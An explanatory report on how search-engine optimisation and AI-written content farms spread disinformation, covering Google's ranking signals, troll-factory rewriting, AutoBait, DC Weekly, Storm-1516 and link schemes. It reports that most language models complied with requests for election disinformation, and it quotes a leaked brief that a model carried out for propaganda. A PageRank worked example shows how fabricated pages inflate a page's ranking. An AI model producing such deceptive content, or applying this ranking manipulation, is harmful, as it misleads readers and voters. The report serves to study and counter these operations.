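# Search-engine optimisation and AI-generated disinformation

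## How search ranking works and how propagandists came to use it

Search-engine optimisation (SEO) is the practice of shaping a page, a site or the links to it so that search engines rank it higher. It dates from the 1990s, when the first search algorithms appeared, and a multi-billion-dollar industry now sells it to businesses. Both businesses and people who spread false information use SEO because readers rarely look far down a list of results. *Search engine manipulation to spread pro-Kremlin propaganda* (Williams and Carley, 2023) cites a 2013 analysis of 300 million clicks on search results, in which 92% of clicks landed on the first page and 51% of those went to the first or second result. In the 2020s, large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to produce text, made false pages much cheaper to write. LLMs also began to write the answers that many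 people now read instead of a list of links.

Disinformation is false or misleading information spread with the intent to deceive. Misinformation is false information regardless of intent, so it also includes a reporter's honest mistake or an invented story that a reader passes on in good faith. Because nobody can determine intent from a web page, researchers often judge whole sites on traits that anyone can check, such as whether they name their editors or correct their errors.

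### Crawling, indexing and ranking

Most of what the public knows about ranking concerns Google, partly because of its size and partly because an American antitrust case revealed some of its inner workings. Google's search works in three stages. In crawling, programs download pages from the web. No central register of web pages exists, so the crawlers find new ones mainly by following links from pages they have already visited. In indexing, Google's software analyses the text, titles and images of each page and stores the results in a database called the index. In serving, the software responds to a user's query by finding matching pages in the index and putting them in order. A page can drop out at any stage. Google sells advertisements separately and does not accept payment to rank a page higher.

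When Google indexes pages, it groups those with similar content and picks one, the canonical page, to show in results. A propagandist who pastes the same article onto fifty sites can therefore expect roughly one listing for it, but rewriting the article for each site gives them a chance at more.

The order of results depends on signals, which are measurable facts about a page, a site or a query. According to Google's *How results are automatically generated*, the most basic sign of relevance is that a page contains the words of the query. Google also counts links from prominent sites in a page's favour. Freshness matters too, and more for news than for dictionary definitions. Google's guide to its ranking systems gives the example of a search for "earthquake", which might normally bring up advice on preparing for one, but news reports if an earthquake has just happened.

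Two exhibits from the antitrust case give more detail. Both are redacted notes of calls with Google engineers, so they summarise the engineers rather than quote them. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), Hyung-Jin Kim lists three fundamental signals: anchors (the links that point to a page), body (the words on it) and clicks (how long past visitors stayed before they went back to the results). Google combines them into a score for how well the page fits the query. A separate score, Q*, represents the page's quality or trustworthiness. It changes little from one query to the next and depends mostly on the site. PageRank, Google's original method of scoring pages by their links, is still one input to Q*, and Kim describes it as a measure of distance from a known good source. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call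 with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), Nayak puts the number of raw signals at over 100.

None of the signals that Kim and Nayak describe measures whether a page is true. Search engines use words, links, clicks and reputation as proxies, which often work well enough because good sites tend to attract good links. A propagandist who wants a page to rank therefore has to imitate these signals. Google runs further systems that raise authoritative pages and demote poor ones, and it shows a notice when it has little confidence in the results for a query. But it says it did not design its relevance systems to judge a page's viewpoint or political leaning.

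### Where optimisation ends and spam begins

Google wants site owners to do some SEO. Its *Search Engine Optimization (SEO) Starter Guide* advises them to write clear titles, consider which words their readers will search for, and promote the site so that other people link to it. Google's policies for web search define spam as techniques that deceive users or manipulate the search system into featuring content prominently. A site that breaks the policies may rank lower in the results or not appear at all.

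Google often allows a practice in one form and treats it as spam in another. A company may pay for a link as advertising if the seller tags the link so that it passes on no ranking credit; without the tag, it is link spam. Using the words that readers search for is good practice, but repeating them until the text sounds unnatural is keyword stuffing. A publisher may put out any number of pages, but if it does so mainly to manipulate rankings and the pages give readers little, Google calls it scaled content abuse, whether AI or people wrote them. Copying other sites' articles and swapping in synonyms counts as scraping.

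These rules mostly concern a publisher's purpose and methods, not the truth of its content. Buying untagged links is a violation even when the page is accurate, but an invented story on a well-built page that earns its own links breaks no rule. Spam enforcement therefore catches disinformation mainly when the publisher also manipulates rankings, for instance through a link scheme, in which a set of sites exists to link to a target.

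Criminals also manipulate search rankings to lead people to malware, software that harms the visitor's device. This is a different problem from disinformation because the download does its damage whether or not the visitor believes the page. Google lists malware and hacked pages as separate abuses.

### Three kinds of publisher

Some publishers of false pages want advertising money and do not care whether the pages are true. Kim recalled content farms that paid students 50 cents an article and produced thousands of articles on each topic. Google started its page-quality team in response, around 2008. In Nayak's account, advertisers built such sites to appear in search results and show visitors ads, at a time when Google judged a page's quality partly by how many other pages linked to it. Such publishers run a false story only while people are searching for it.

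Other publishers use SEO to reach people they want to persuade. Williams and Carley studied seven outlets that the US State Department had identified as Kremlin-backed proxies. They call the outlets pseudo-think tanks because the sites mix news, policy analysis and propaganda for Western readers. Such publishers want visitors even if the visits bring in no money, and they can run a site at a loss for as long as someone covers the losses.

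Other publishers are contractors, paid to persuade people on a client's behalf. The Ukrainian outlet Texty, in *Operation “New Coat of Paint”*, describes low-quality websites that appear to sell reputation repair to scandal-hit politicians and to pundits who used to work for pro-Russian television channels. The operators of a site funded by such fees need no cause of their own and could as easily work for the other side. The differences between publishers matter because losing advertising would ruin a content farm but barely affect a propaganda outlet with a sponsor.

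The Federal News Agency (FAN) of St Petersburg grew out of the Internet Research Agency, the company that journalists nicknamed the troll factory. *Russia’s Infamous ‘Troll Factory’ Is Now Posing as a Media Empire* (Kovalev, 2017) summarises an investigation of FAN by the Russian news site RBC. By 2017 FAN was the hub of 16 news sites with more than 200 full-time journalists and editors and over 30 million page views a month. FAN is hard to classify because it operated like a media business, paying above the market rate and sending reporters to the front lines in Syria, but most of its sites earned little or nothing from advertising. RBC estimated the running costs at about $350,000 a month, so the sites would have needed nearly $12 of advertising per thousand page views to break even.

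Advertising was therefore an unlikely motive. FAN's alleged sponsor was Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman with close ties to the Kremlin. If he paid for the sites himself to spread a message, FAN was a persuader; if the state repaid him, it was a contractor. RBC could not establish whose money kept FAN going. So the scheme distinguishes advertising businesses from the other two kinds fairly well, but it is much less reliable for telling persuaders from contractors, because that takes financial records that outsiders seldom see.

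### Writing for search engines at the troll factory

The Internet Research Agency became notorious for the social media accounts it aimed at Americans before the 2016 election, but by 2014 some of its staff were already writing for search engines. Vitaly Bespalov, a young journalist from Siberia, took a job there that September without knowing what the company did. He says he stayed for three and a half months so that he could write about it. In GBH's *A mole among trolls* (2018), he recalls having to rewrite 20 articles a day for a handful of fake Ukrainian news sites. Each rewrite had to look original and lean towards Russia. The "annexation" of Crimea became its "reunification", and the government in Kyiv became "a fascist junta".

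Bespalov told NBC News in 2017 that the articles were rewritten to get them to the top of search results, and that they were to be "70 percent" original text (*Russian troll describes work in the infamous misinformation factory*). Williams and Carley write that the rewrites kept roughly 70% of the source article, which looks like a misreading. NBC's wording suggests the opposite, and keeping more of the source would have made a search engine more likely to treat the two pages as duplicates and show only one. Bespalov's articles also cited blog posts written by colleagues on another floor. Other staff posed as Ukrainians in comments under the stories, and a marketing team spread all of it on social media.

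Marat Burkhard, who worked in a different department, described cruder methods in *One Professional Russian Troll Tells All* (Volchek and Sindelar, 2015). His team of three staged arguments on the forums of Russian towns, with a quota of 135 comments per 12-hour shift. Every assignment came with five keywords for search engines, which the writers had to repeat without changing the grammatical endings. This is awkward in Russian, where a noun's ending depends on its role in the sentence. Volchek and Sindelar write that one of these topics rose to the top of Yandex, the Russian search engine, but they give no measurements.

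Both men describe what their managers told them to do, but neither gives figures on whether it worked. Bespalov thinks the fake Ukrainian sites were aimed at Russians, to quiet their doubts about the war, rather than at Ukrainians.

The labour was cheap. According to Time (2018), Bespalov earned 45,000 roubles a month, then about $700. At 20 articles a day and 15 to 22 shifts a month, that comes to roughly $1.60 to $2.30 in wages per article, excluding the cost of managers, guards and rent.

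### What Bradshaw found

In December 2016 the journalist Carole Cadwalladr reported that when she asked Google whether the Holocaust had happened, the first result was a neo-Nazi site that denied it. Similar pages held the third, fifth, seventh and ninth places. According to Nayak, Google then changed its ranking so that reliable pages came first. A single query is little evidence of how often this happened. *Disinformation optimised* (Bradshaw, 2019) examined tens of thousands of queries.

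Samantha Bradshaw, of the Oxford Internet Institute, studied the 29 "junk news" sites that social media users had shared most around the 2018 US midterm elections. Five trained coders had labelled a site as junk if it failed on at least three of five counts: professional standards, style, credibility, bias, and counterfeiting of established news brands. Bradshaw got her ranking data from SpyFu, a company that sells search statistics to marketers. SpyFu had recorded one of the 29 sites in Google's top 50 results for 88,662 search terms between January 2016 and March 2019.

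Paid advertising hardly mattered, and only two of the sites bought Google ads. For Infowars, the broadcaster Alex Jones's conspiracy site, ads brought about 2,000 clicks on average, compared with 964,000 from ordinary results. When a junk site ranked first, the user had often typed its name, such as "infowars" or "breitbart". Junk sites also ranked first for loaded or obscure phrases such as "gun control myths" and "feminizing uranium". Bradshaw interprets these as data voids, searches for which few or no reliable pages exist. For most of these phrases, junk sites did not stay in first place for long.

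In August 2017, after Google had announced changes to its algorithms, the junk sites began to appear for far fewer search terms. Eight mainstream news outlets had no similar drop. Almost a year later, the leading junk sites had recovered some of the loss, but not most of it.

The comparison with mainstream outlets makes Google's changes the likeliest cause of the drop, even though Bradshaw could only match dates. Her headline claim, that SEO was the most important way for these sites to get found on Google, is less secure. SpyFu recorded where a site ranked and not what its owners had done to get there, and a site can come first for its own name with no optimisation at all. The sample was American and mostly right-wing, and it included outlets such as The Federalist and Raw Story, whose partisan journalism many people would not call disinformation. (For The Federalist, Bradshaw's own numbers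 conflict: no first places in her text, 200 in her table.)

Bradshaw judged the problem on Google "not as dramatic as it is sometimes portrayed", because most visitors had searched for these sites by name. She also cited an audit by Metaxa-Kakavouli and Torres-Echeverry, who collected Google's top ten results for congressional candidates over the 26 weeks before the 2016 election. Only 1.5% of the results came from domains that the fact-checkers at PolitiFact had flagged as fake news.

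### Cheap pages and written answers

Generative AI has since removed most of the cost of paying writers. The security company Recorded Future (2025) found evidence that CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites, generates articles with language models that it hosts itself, probably two uncensored versions of a small Llama 3 model from Meta. According to Euromaidan Press' *Former Florida cop turned Kremlin operative, spreading Russian propaganda*, the network uses them to rewrite articles from legitimate media, as Bespalov did by hand. Some of the staff may even be the same. Euromaidan Press treats CopyCop and Storm-1516 as the same network, and Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026) reports that Storm-1516 is believed to include former employees of Prigozhin's troll factory. Kim, whose team at Google had fought the 50-cent content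 farms, said that people still complain about page quality and that "AI makes it worse".

Readers can also now take in a claim without choosing a site from a list, because an AI answer engine searches the web and writes one answer from what it finds. Ranking still matters because the engine needs a way to select pages. According to Nayak, Google's Gemini app can ground its responses in results from a fast version of Google's search. Google's spam policies now also cover attempts to manipulate the AI responses in its search engine.

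Propagandists are planning to target both search engines and AI platforms. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Infiltrates AI and Search Engines With Massive Fabricated News Network* relays a June 2026 Bloomberg report on leaked files from Russia's Social Design Agency, an organisation with links to earlier Kremlin campaigns. One plan, for Germany, was to edit 100 articles a month to raise their search rankings and use the edited text to "train" six AI platforms. By the agency's own count in the same document, it had already made about 200,000 web pages for the campaign.

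## How AI-written news sites and propaganda sites are made

People who run AI-written news sites mostly use a language model to reword other outlets' articles, a job Vitaly Bespalov did himself at the troll factory. Most of them want advertising money. A smaller group serves a political sponsor and uses nearly the same methods.

### From topic to page

Operators who depend on Google search write about whatever people are already looking up. Many French operators aim instead at Google Discover, a feed in Google's app and on Android phones that recommends articles based on a user's earlier searches and activity. Nobody types a query into Discover, so operators have to guess what people will tap on, and the easiest approach is to publish a lot. Jean-Marc Manach, an investigative journalist at the French news site Next, has tracked these sites since early 2024. He told Jordaan (2026), in *He's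 found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*, that he had seen one journalist publish 500 articles a day, including several versions of the same stories to improve the odds that Discover or Microsoft's MSN portal would pick one up.

The operator then needs source text, and usually takes it from real newsrooms. Some of the articles Manach found were French translations of stories from outlets such as Politico and Euronews. Others were AI paraphrases of journalists' work, made to avoid complaints of duplicate content. Paraphrasing also makes Google less likely to filter the page out as a duplicate. One site plagiarised about 6,000 articles a day, according to Manach, and more than 40 French media outlets filed a legal complaint against it.

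Some stories have no source. *Journalist says 4,000 fake AI news websites created to game Google algorithms* (Waugh, 2025) lists several that Discover recommended. One was that banknotes would disappear from France in October 2025, and another was that the government would take money from savings accounts to pay for the war in Ukraine. Manach says that some operators knowingly publish false stories because frightening headlines get clicks, while in other cases the language model made the story up. If software invented a story and the operator never read it, the story doesn't fit the usual definition of disinformation well, because the operator can hardly be lying about its contents. The operator is still deceiving readers about whether a journalist wrote it.

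Outsiders rarely see the instructions that operators give the model. But in March 2026, the advertising-verification company DoubleVerify described a group that had left its prompts in the code of its web pages. The group's network, named AutoBait by DoubleVerify, had more than 200 sites, according to Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026). The group told the model to open each slideshow with "the most sensational or shocking points", to put fear, anger, shock or relief into every paragraph, and to generate photographs that looked as if an ordinary person had taken them on a phone. None of the instructions that Axios quotes concerns accuracy, and the articles often made no sense.

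Operators also invent journalists because readers expect a byline, and Manach says that some create fake LinkedIn profiles for them. The practice has spread beyond content farms. At one of France's three main internet media groups, he found websites where half of the journalists did not exist.

Operators also use many web addresses. Many of the AutoBait domains had belonged to genuine sites whose owners let the registration lapse, which gave the new operators the old sites' history and some of their traffic. One had belonged to a financial blogger who died. The WIRED journalist Kate Knibbs had earlier traced more than 2,000 taken-over sites to a single entrepreneur in Serbia. They included the Hong Kong newspaper Apple Daily and a former official Vatican website, according to Online Journalism Awards' *Kate Knibbs covers the Generative AI Media Muck*. In France, Manach attributes more than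 75% of the sites on his list to fewer than 300 operators, most of them one-person or very small businesses. About 100 of these operators run link farms of more than 20 news sites each.

### What an article costs and what it earns

*Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2025) compared the price of human and machine writing. For human writing, it used the price charged by Xiezuobang, a content service, which was 100 renminbi (about $15) for an article of 500 to 800 words. At that price, ten articles a day would cost around $4,500 a month. The same 300 articles would cost $0.30 through the paid interface to Google's Gemini model, or $9 on a rented machine running Llama 3, a model anyone can download.

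| What the money paid for | Cost per article | Source |
|---|---|---|
| An article ordered from Xiezuobang | about $15 | Williams and colleagues |
| Bespalov's wages at the troll factory, 2014 | $1.60 to $2.30 | Calculated from his salary and quota |
| An AutoBait article page | under $2.25 | Axios |
| Text from Llama 3 on a rented machine | 3 cents | Williams and colleagues |
| Text from Gemini | 0.1 cent | Williams and colleagues |

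Generating the text now costs almost nothing. A finished page can cost much more, and DoubleVerify's upper limit for AutoBait is about what Bespalov earned for an article. The figures for Llama and Gemini exclude images, web addresses and setup labour. In June 2024 a journalist at 404 Media paid a freelancer $365.63 for a complete site, which published 53 articles in one day. At that rate, the fee would fall below a dollar per article within a week.

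Safety training did little to make disinformation harder to produce with AI. Williams and colleagues sent 2,200 requests for British election disinformation to 13 models released between 2019 and 2024, and most of the models broadly complied without any special prompting tricks. The few that refused also turned down harmless requests about elections.

Suppose adverts bring in $5 per thousand page views, a round figure chosen for illustration. A $15 article then needs 3,000 views to pay for itself and a $2.25 page needs 450, while a text that costs a tenth of a cent pays for itself with the first visitor. An operator who publishes texts at that cost can afford to have nearly all of them go unread.

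A few make a lot of money. Manach says two operators made more than $2 million in three months from one English-language site that Discover recommended. Automated systems place the adverts, so brands often do not know where their adverts appear. NewsGuard (2026), an American company that rates the reliability of news sites, gives the example of "News 24". In October 2025 this site falsely reported that Coca-Cola had threatened to end its sponsorship of the Super Bowl if the rapper Bad Bunny performed there. Coca-Cola does not sponsor the Super Bowl. Adverts for brands including Expedia, AT&T and YouTube ran with the story.

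Other operators sell backlinks to customers who want their own sites to rank higher, so they hardly need anyone to read the articles. From 2023 some also sold video lessons on how to "hack" Discover with generative AI. Manach thinks these lessons explain why the business grew so fast in France. Some operators there now call the market overcrowded and have started looking abroad.

### Brown Brothers Media

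Operators like AutoBait's start from abandoned domains, but Brown Brothers Media bought working publications. Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026) investigated the company in *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire*. It belongs to the brothers Justin, Lachlan and Brendan Brown, who came from Australia and set up in Vietnam. Before AI was good enough, they had gig workers in Southeast Asia write cheap articles, according to AV Club's *Read This*, which summarises the investigation. Former insiders said that in 2024 the company dismissed a large proportion of its writers as it adopted generative AI. A few months later, Justin Brown published a video arguing that writers should be "scared right now".

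The company looked for struggling titles with an established readership, among them *Space Daily*, *Silicon Canals* and *VegOut*. It then filled them with AI-generated articles, many thousands a month by the reporters' count. Maggie Ortlieb, who founded *VegOut* and ran it for about ten years before selling it, said the new owners had turned it into "just another AI-written content website". The company admitted some use of AI as a writing aid, but the reporters concluded that much of the material was entirely AI-generated. They also found plagiarism, fabrication and invented experts with false credentials.

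In 2025 the company announced that its network had passed 50 million page views a month. Outsiders cannot easily check this figure, because reliable traffic data comes from a site's internal records. The reporters saw its articles at the very top of the "For You" page in Google News, often as slight variations on one story, and most of the traffic seemed to come from Google.

When the reporters began asking questions, the company deleted large amounts of content. Harrison Dupré and Christian reported in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (2026) that by 30 September 2026, 13 days after the investigation appeared, the company had stopped publishing, at least for the time being. Before the investigation was published, Google had given them only a generic comment and had taken no lasting action that they could see, but this appeared to change afterwards. The brothers who bought the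 sites deceived readers to gain traffic and needed no political aim to do so, but a propagandist could buy a trusted title in the same way.

### How many such sites exist

In May 2023, NewsGuard published its first count of news sites that appeared to be written mostly or entirely by AI, and found 49 in seven languages. *The rise of AI-generated news websites*, from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, says analysts searched for phrases that chatbots often produce, then checked the sites using text classification. By March 2026, NewsGuard had counted 3,006 sites, more than twice as many as a year before, and estimated that the total was growing by 300 to 500 a month.

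NewsGuard calls a site an AI content farm if AI produces a substantial portion of its content, the site does not clearly disclose this, and an average reader would assume that human writers or journalists had produced the content. For its public tracker, NewsGuard also requires strong evidence that the site publishes without significant human oversight, according to *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation* by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues.

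Some of the rise from 49 to 3,006 comes from better searching. The 2023 method could find only sites with stray chatbot phrases in their articles, whereas NewsGuard now uses AI-detection software and has analysts check the results. The monthly growth rate is also uncertain. Jordaan gives a NewsGuard total of 3,749 in July 2026, 743 more than in March, but four months at the stated rate should have added 1,200 to 2,000. Growth may have slowed, or the published total may lag behind NewsGuard's own database, which advertisers and technology companies pay to access.

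The count excludes sites that disclose their use of AI and, under the fourth criterion, sites where an editor substantially edits the text. It includes sites in 16 languages, but none in Hindi, Japanese or Polish. The criteria do not require a site to publish anything false, and the articles on the site that 404 Media commissioned were accurate, as far as the journalist could tell. NewsGuard linked 358 of its 3,006 sites, about 12%, to Storm-1516, the Russian operation behind the CopyCop network. This smaller figure is a better guide to organised propaganda than the full total, though it covers only one operation.

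Manach's list is much longer. He had about 75 sites in May 2024, 1,000 in February 2025 and more than 4,000 in July 2025. GESTE, Médiamétrie and Next's *Les sites d'information générés par l'IA poursuivent leur progression* (2026) puts the list at nearly 15,000. Most of the sites are in French, so the journalist and his helpers have listed several times as many sites in one language as NewsGuard has in 16.

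Much of the gap comes from a looser definition. *Mesurer l'impact des Sites Gen IA* (Krug and Manach, 2025) describes the sites as "wholly or partly" AI-generated, while NewsGuard requires a substantial portion to be. The methods differ too. Manach avoids automatic detectors, which he says produce too many false positives and false negatives. He checks how many articles an author publishes and at what hours, whether that author exists, and which other sites share the same owner or advertising account. A shared account can lead him to a whole network at once.

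As a result, a few large networks can dominate the total. Manach says that some operators run more than 100 sites, and that link farms can exceed 10,000. If he listed every site in a farm that size, they would make up more than half of his list. Few of the sites reach many readers through Discover. Of the 8,900 on the list in December 2025, only 251 had appeared among the 1,000 sites that Discover recommended most. Manach keeps the full list secret, partly because operators move to new addresses once exposed. Other researchers therefore cannot check the list as a whole, but readers can check individual sites with a browser extension from Next.

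Hans Hanley and Zakir Durumeric had earlier counted articles instead of sites. According to Williams and colleagues, they found that machine-written articles increased by 57.3% on mainstream news sites and by 474% on disinformation sites between January 2022 and May 2023. This period ended months after ChatGPT's release, so the figures describe the start of the change.

### DC Weekly before and after AI

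A propagandist with a sponsor still needs a site that looks like a real news outlet. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compares one such site before and after it adopted AI. The site, DC Weekly, posed as an American publication, with a professional template and entirely fictional journalists. In December 2023 the BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, where most of the study's authors work, exposed it as part of a Russian influence operation.

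Most of the articles AI produced for DC Weekly were probably background. They gave cover to more than a dozen invented stories that the site's operators wanted people to believe, largely about corruption in Ukraine. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated on social media the false story that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts.

The researchers downloaded nearly every post on the site and analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. Until 20 September, staff copied stories word for word, mostly from the hyperpartisan American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, and replaced the source's name with their own. From that date the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures often still matched a story published elsewhere that day. One article from 20 September carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated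 it.

Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The researchers used the site's busier months as the baseline because output had slowed in the two months before the switch, and including those would have exaggerated the effect. Easier writing cannot fully explain the increase, since copying and pasting already took very little effort. The increase may be partly because AI also helped choose the stories. Some articles included a leaked score, such as 75 for a Fox News report on alleged abuses at the US tax agency, with a sentence explaining why the story mattered. The operators presumably rewrote the stories that scored highest. The researchers acknowledge that other things inside the operation may have changed at the same time.

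AI also gave the operators a wider choice of sources. Previously they had to copy from sites that already had the slant they wanted, but now they could take a mainstream report, or a translated Russian one, and have the model add the slant. Leaked notes described one article as critical of US support for the war and cynical about NATO, and another as favouring Republicans and Trump.

To measure range, the researchers used a topic model, a program that sorts words into topics (28 in this case) and estimates how much of each article belongs to each topic. They calculated the entropy of those shares, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is one topic's share of the article. Entropy is zero for an article about a single topic and grows as the mixture becomes more even. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of about 55%, which Wack and colleagues call almost double. Because this is an average over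 single articles, it shows that the typical article mixed more topics, not necessarily that the whole site covered more of them. A separate test found much more about guns and crime in October than in June, even after allowing for coverage of Ukraine and Israel.

To test persuasiveness, the researchers showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from a set of ten from each period. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree with their main point. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible whichever period's articles they read. With only 20 articles on one subject, the study could have missed a modest difference. Professional partisans at other outlets had written the older articles, so the model was roughly as persuasive as experienced writers.

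### A ten-point brief for French readers

By 2025 the same operation was running dozens of French sites. For *Propaganda Forensics* (2026), Icard, Vuichard and colleagues collected 2,646 articles published on 84 of them between December 2024 and December 2025. The sites posed as news media and were already going offline, so the researchers saved what they could still reach. They started from the work of Recorded Future and VIGINUM, the French state agency that monitors foreign interference online, which had both attributed the sites to Storm-1516. For comparison they used 2,385 human-written articles from the group that owns Ouest-France, a newspaper the campaign had impersonated. Several of the researchers work for that group.

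Researchers used a language model to search the propaganda for traces of how it was made, and found them on 50 of the 84 sites. In 81 articles, most of them from one site, the writer claimed an identity that the prompt had evidently assigned, typically an expert with over 30 years of experience. Another 42 contained stray English, and 115 contained remarks about the task, such as a note that the original article did not mention Macron. Together these make up about 9% of the collection. Nobody checked the model's results against human judgement, so the numbers are approximate.

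One article, about Jeffrey Epstein and Ghislaine Maxwell, opened with a complete checklist in which the model reported how it had carried out ten instructions:

1. Extract the article.
2. Rewrite it in French.
3. Make it different but keep its essence and characters.
4. Do not mention other media.
5. Condemn Macron.
6. Condemn Zelensky.
7. Condemn Ukraine's military leadership.
8. Focus on France's economic problems, if the original mentions them.
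9. Talk about Putin positively.
10. Do not write about people whom the original does not mention.

The first instruction suggests that the operators fed in whole web pages and left the model to find the article among the menus and adverts. The third and fourth hide where the text came from. The political instructions have nothing to do with Epstein, which suggests that the operators attached the same brief to every article. That would explain why another article in the collection blames Macron's government for harming the economy by ignoring thefts of expensive bicycles. Nobody seems to have read the Epstein article before it went online, since the checklist was still at the top.

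The model did not write especially good propaganda. According to the checklist, it had added a "direct condemnation" of Zelensky, but the article's only criticism of him is that his statements "sometimes appear to contradict the promises made". The article also warns readers against conspiracy theories while repeating several.

Only one article contains the full checklist, so Icard and colleagues looked for its effects across the collection. About 11% of sentences in the propaganda contained a quotation, compared with 32% in the newspaper articles, as one would expect from writers told not to mention other media. The propaganda was also more subjective and negative, and grew more negative towards the end of an article. Nearly 10% of the propaganda articles shared more than half of their sentences with another article in the collection, compared with 2.5% of the newspaper articles. These differences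 are consistent with the instructions, but propaganda written by people might well differ from a mainstream newspaper in similar ways, so the leaked instructions are much stronger evidence of how the sites worked.

The researchers also tested Recorded Future's conclusion that the operators used versions of Llama 3. When asked to improve a text, language models tend to change AI-written text less than human writing. The researchers therefore had seven models rewrite both collections and scored each rewrite as 1 − *d*/*L*, where *d* is the number of single-character edits between the original and the rewrite and *L* is the length of the longer text. A score of 1 means that nothing changed. As predicted, all three suspected Llama-based models changed the propaganda less than the newspaper articles. But so did Mistral and Zephyr, two related models that nobody had suspected, and the effect was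 strongest for Mistral. The result is consistent with the use of Llama 3, but it does not rule out a Mistral model, or both.

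## How false pages reach the top of search results

A new web page has no links, clicks or history, so a search engine has little basis for ranking it highly. Someone who wants a false page to rank can build links to it, put it on a site that already has a reputation, or aim it at searches that few other pages answer. These methods are older than generative AI, but several require a lot of text, which AI can now produce for almost nothing.

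### How links raise a page

In the 2000s, pranksters used links to manipulate Google's search results. They put the words "miserable failure" on their own sites and linked them to George W. Bush's biography, until Google showed the biography to anyone who searched for that phrase. Similar "Google bombs" led searches for "liar" to a page about Tony Blair, then the British prime minister (Fortune, 2024). Google changed its algorithm in 2007 to stop such pranks.

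Google bombs worked through the wording of links. PageRank ignores the wording and scores a page by how many links it has and how highly the linking pages score themselves. In an early version, the score of a page *p* is

PR(*p*) = (1 − *d*) + *d* × Σ PR(*q*) / L(*q*)

The sum covers every page *q* that links to *p*, and L(*q*) is the number of links on *q*. The constant *d* is usually 0.85, so every page gets a base score of 0.15 and passes on 85% of its score, divided equally among the pages it links to. Because the scores depend on one another, a computer starts from a guess and recalculates them until they barely change. The average score is 1 if every page links to something.

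Suppose a propagandist publishes a page that nobody links to. Its score is 0.15. The propagandist then makes five more pages that nobody links to, each of whose only link is to the first page. Each of the five also scores 0.15, so it passes on 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275. The first page now scores 0.15 + 5 × 0.1275 = 0.79, about five times its original score.

It rises further if the target links back to the five pages. If the target's score is *T*, each of the five now scores 0.15 + 0.85 × *T*/5, or 0.15 + 0.17*T*. The target's own score is then

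*T* = 0.15 + 0.85 × 5 × (0.15 + 0.17*T*) = 0.7875 + 0.7225*T*

which gives *T* = 2.84. The page now scores nearly three times the average, and nobody except its owner has linked to it.

This works because every page gets a score of 0.15 even if nothing links to it, so anyone can raise a page's score by making new pages that link to it. A link from a respected page adds far more. A page with a score of 10 and five links passes on 1.7 through each, as much as 13 of the propagandist's new pages combined. But respected sites rarely link to propaganda, while new pages cost little to make. Google now combines PageRank with many other signals, so the example shows why people build links but doesn't show how far a page would climb today.

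### Why search engines discount such links

A link is good evidence about a page when somebody made it because they thought the page was worth reading, but it is no evidence if the page's owner made or bought it. Carragher, Williams and Carley (2024), in *Misinformation Resilient Search Rankings with Webgraph-based Interventions*, describe this problem as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people start aiming at it. If a search engine counted all links equally, it would rank pages partly by how much their owners spent on links.

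One remedy, called TrustRank, gives the starting score only to a chosen set of reliable sites. In the example above, the five new pages and the target would all score zero, however many pages the propagandist added, until a trusted site linked to them directly or through other sites. Google may do something similar, since its engineer Hyung-Jin Kim described PageRank as a measure of distance from a known good source.

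Anti-TrustRank starts from known spam and follows links backwards, giving a bad score to sites that link to spam and then to the sites that link to those. When Carragher and colleagues ran it from a list of suspected link schemes, six of the ten worst-scoring domains belonged to a single SEO service. The other four included Blogspot, WordPress and Wikipedia, which carry many legitimate links, so a search engine that ignored every link from a badly scoring site would also lose useful evidence.

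A search engine can also demote the page a link points to instead of just ignoring the link. This is riskier because site owners cannot control who links to them, and a business could buy bad links to a competitor's site to get it demoted.

### The links behind seven pro-Kremlin sites

Williams and Carley produced the main study of link schemes for propaganda. In September 2022, they took data from Ahrefs, a company that tracks links and rankings, on the seven pro-Kremlin pseudo-think tanks and 24 comparison think tanks, of which the American ones were all conservative. For each group, they averaged the Google positions for its top 1,000 search phrases.

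| Group | Sites | Backlinks | Average Google position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-Kremlin pseudo-think tanks | 7 | 30.8 million | 34 |
| US think tanks | 8 | 14.1 million | 7 |
| European think tanks | 8 | 4.6 million | 11 |
| Russian think tanks | 8 | 1.0 million | 35 |

Most of the pseudo-think tanks' incoming links came from low-quality sites. Ahrefs gives each domain a score from 0 to 100 based on PageRank. Sites that linked only to the pseudo-think tanks averaged 17, and all the other linking sites averaged 36. The site with the most links, Distinctionsmatter, linked 6.6 million times to one pseudo-think tank, Global Research. Distinctionsmatter named no author and had no advertising or other obvious source of income. Williams and Carley inspected the 15 sites with the most links and judged that 13 existed to spread pro-Kremlin propaganda or to raise the ranking of sites that did.

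The total of 30.8 million links is less significant than it seems, because Global Research alone received 22.1 million of them. A single site owner can also create a million backlinks by adding one link to a sidebar that appears on every page. That owner might be a paid link builder or an admirer with a large blog. Williams and Carley inferred the sites' purpose from their appearance and links, and did not establish who ran or paid for them.

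*Extending the BEND Framework to Webgraphs* (Carragher, Herdrich and colleagues, 2025) re-examined most of these sites with newer data. The sites linking to pseudo-think tanks were still the weakest, with an average score of 31, against 43 for the American group and 46 for the European one. But it was normal for the same site to link to several think tanks in a group. About 3,400 sites linked to two or more of the pseudo-think tanks, and 3,300 linked to two or more of the European think tanks. The low quality of the links is therefore better evidence of a scheme than the overlap.

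Each page shows about ten results, so an average position of 34 is on the fourth page, where hardly anyone looks. The pseudo-think tanks had more than twice as many links as the American think tanks but ranked far below them, so the links evidently did not lead to good positions in general. Williams and Carley concluded that Google appeared to be penalising the sites, perhaps because of the links.

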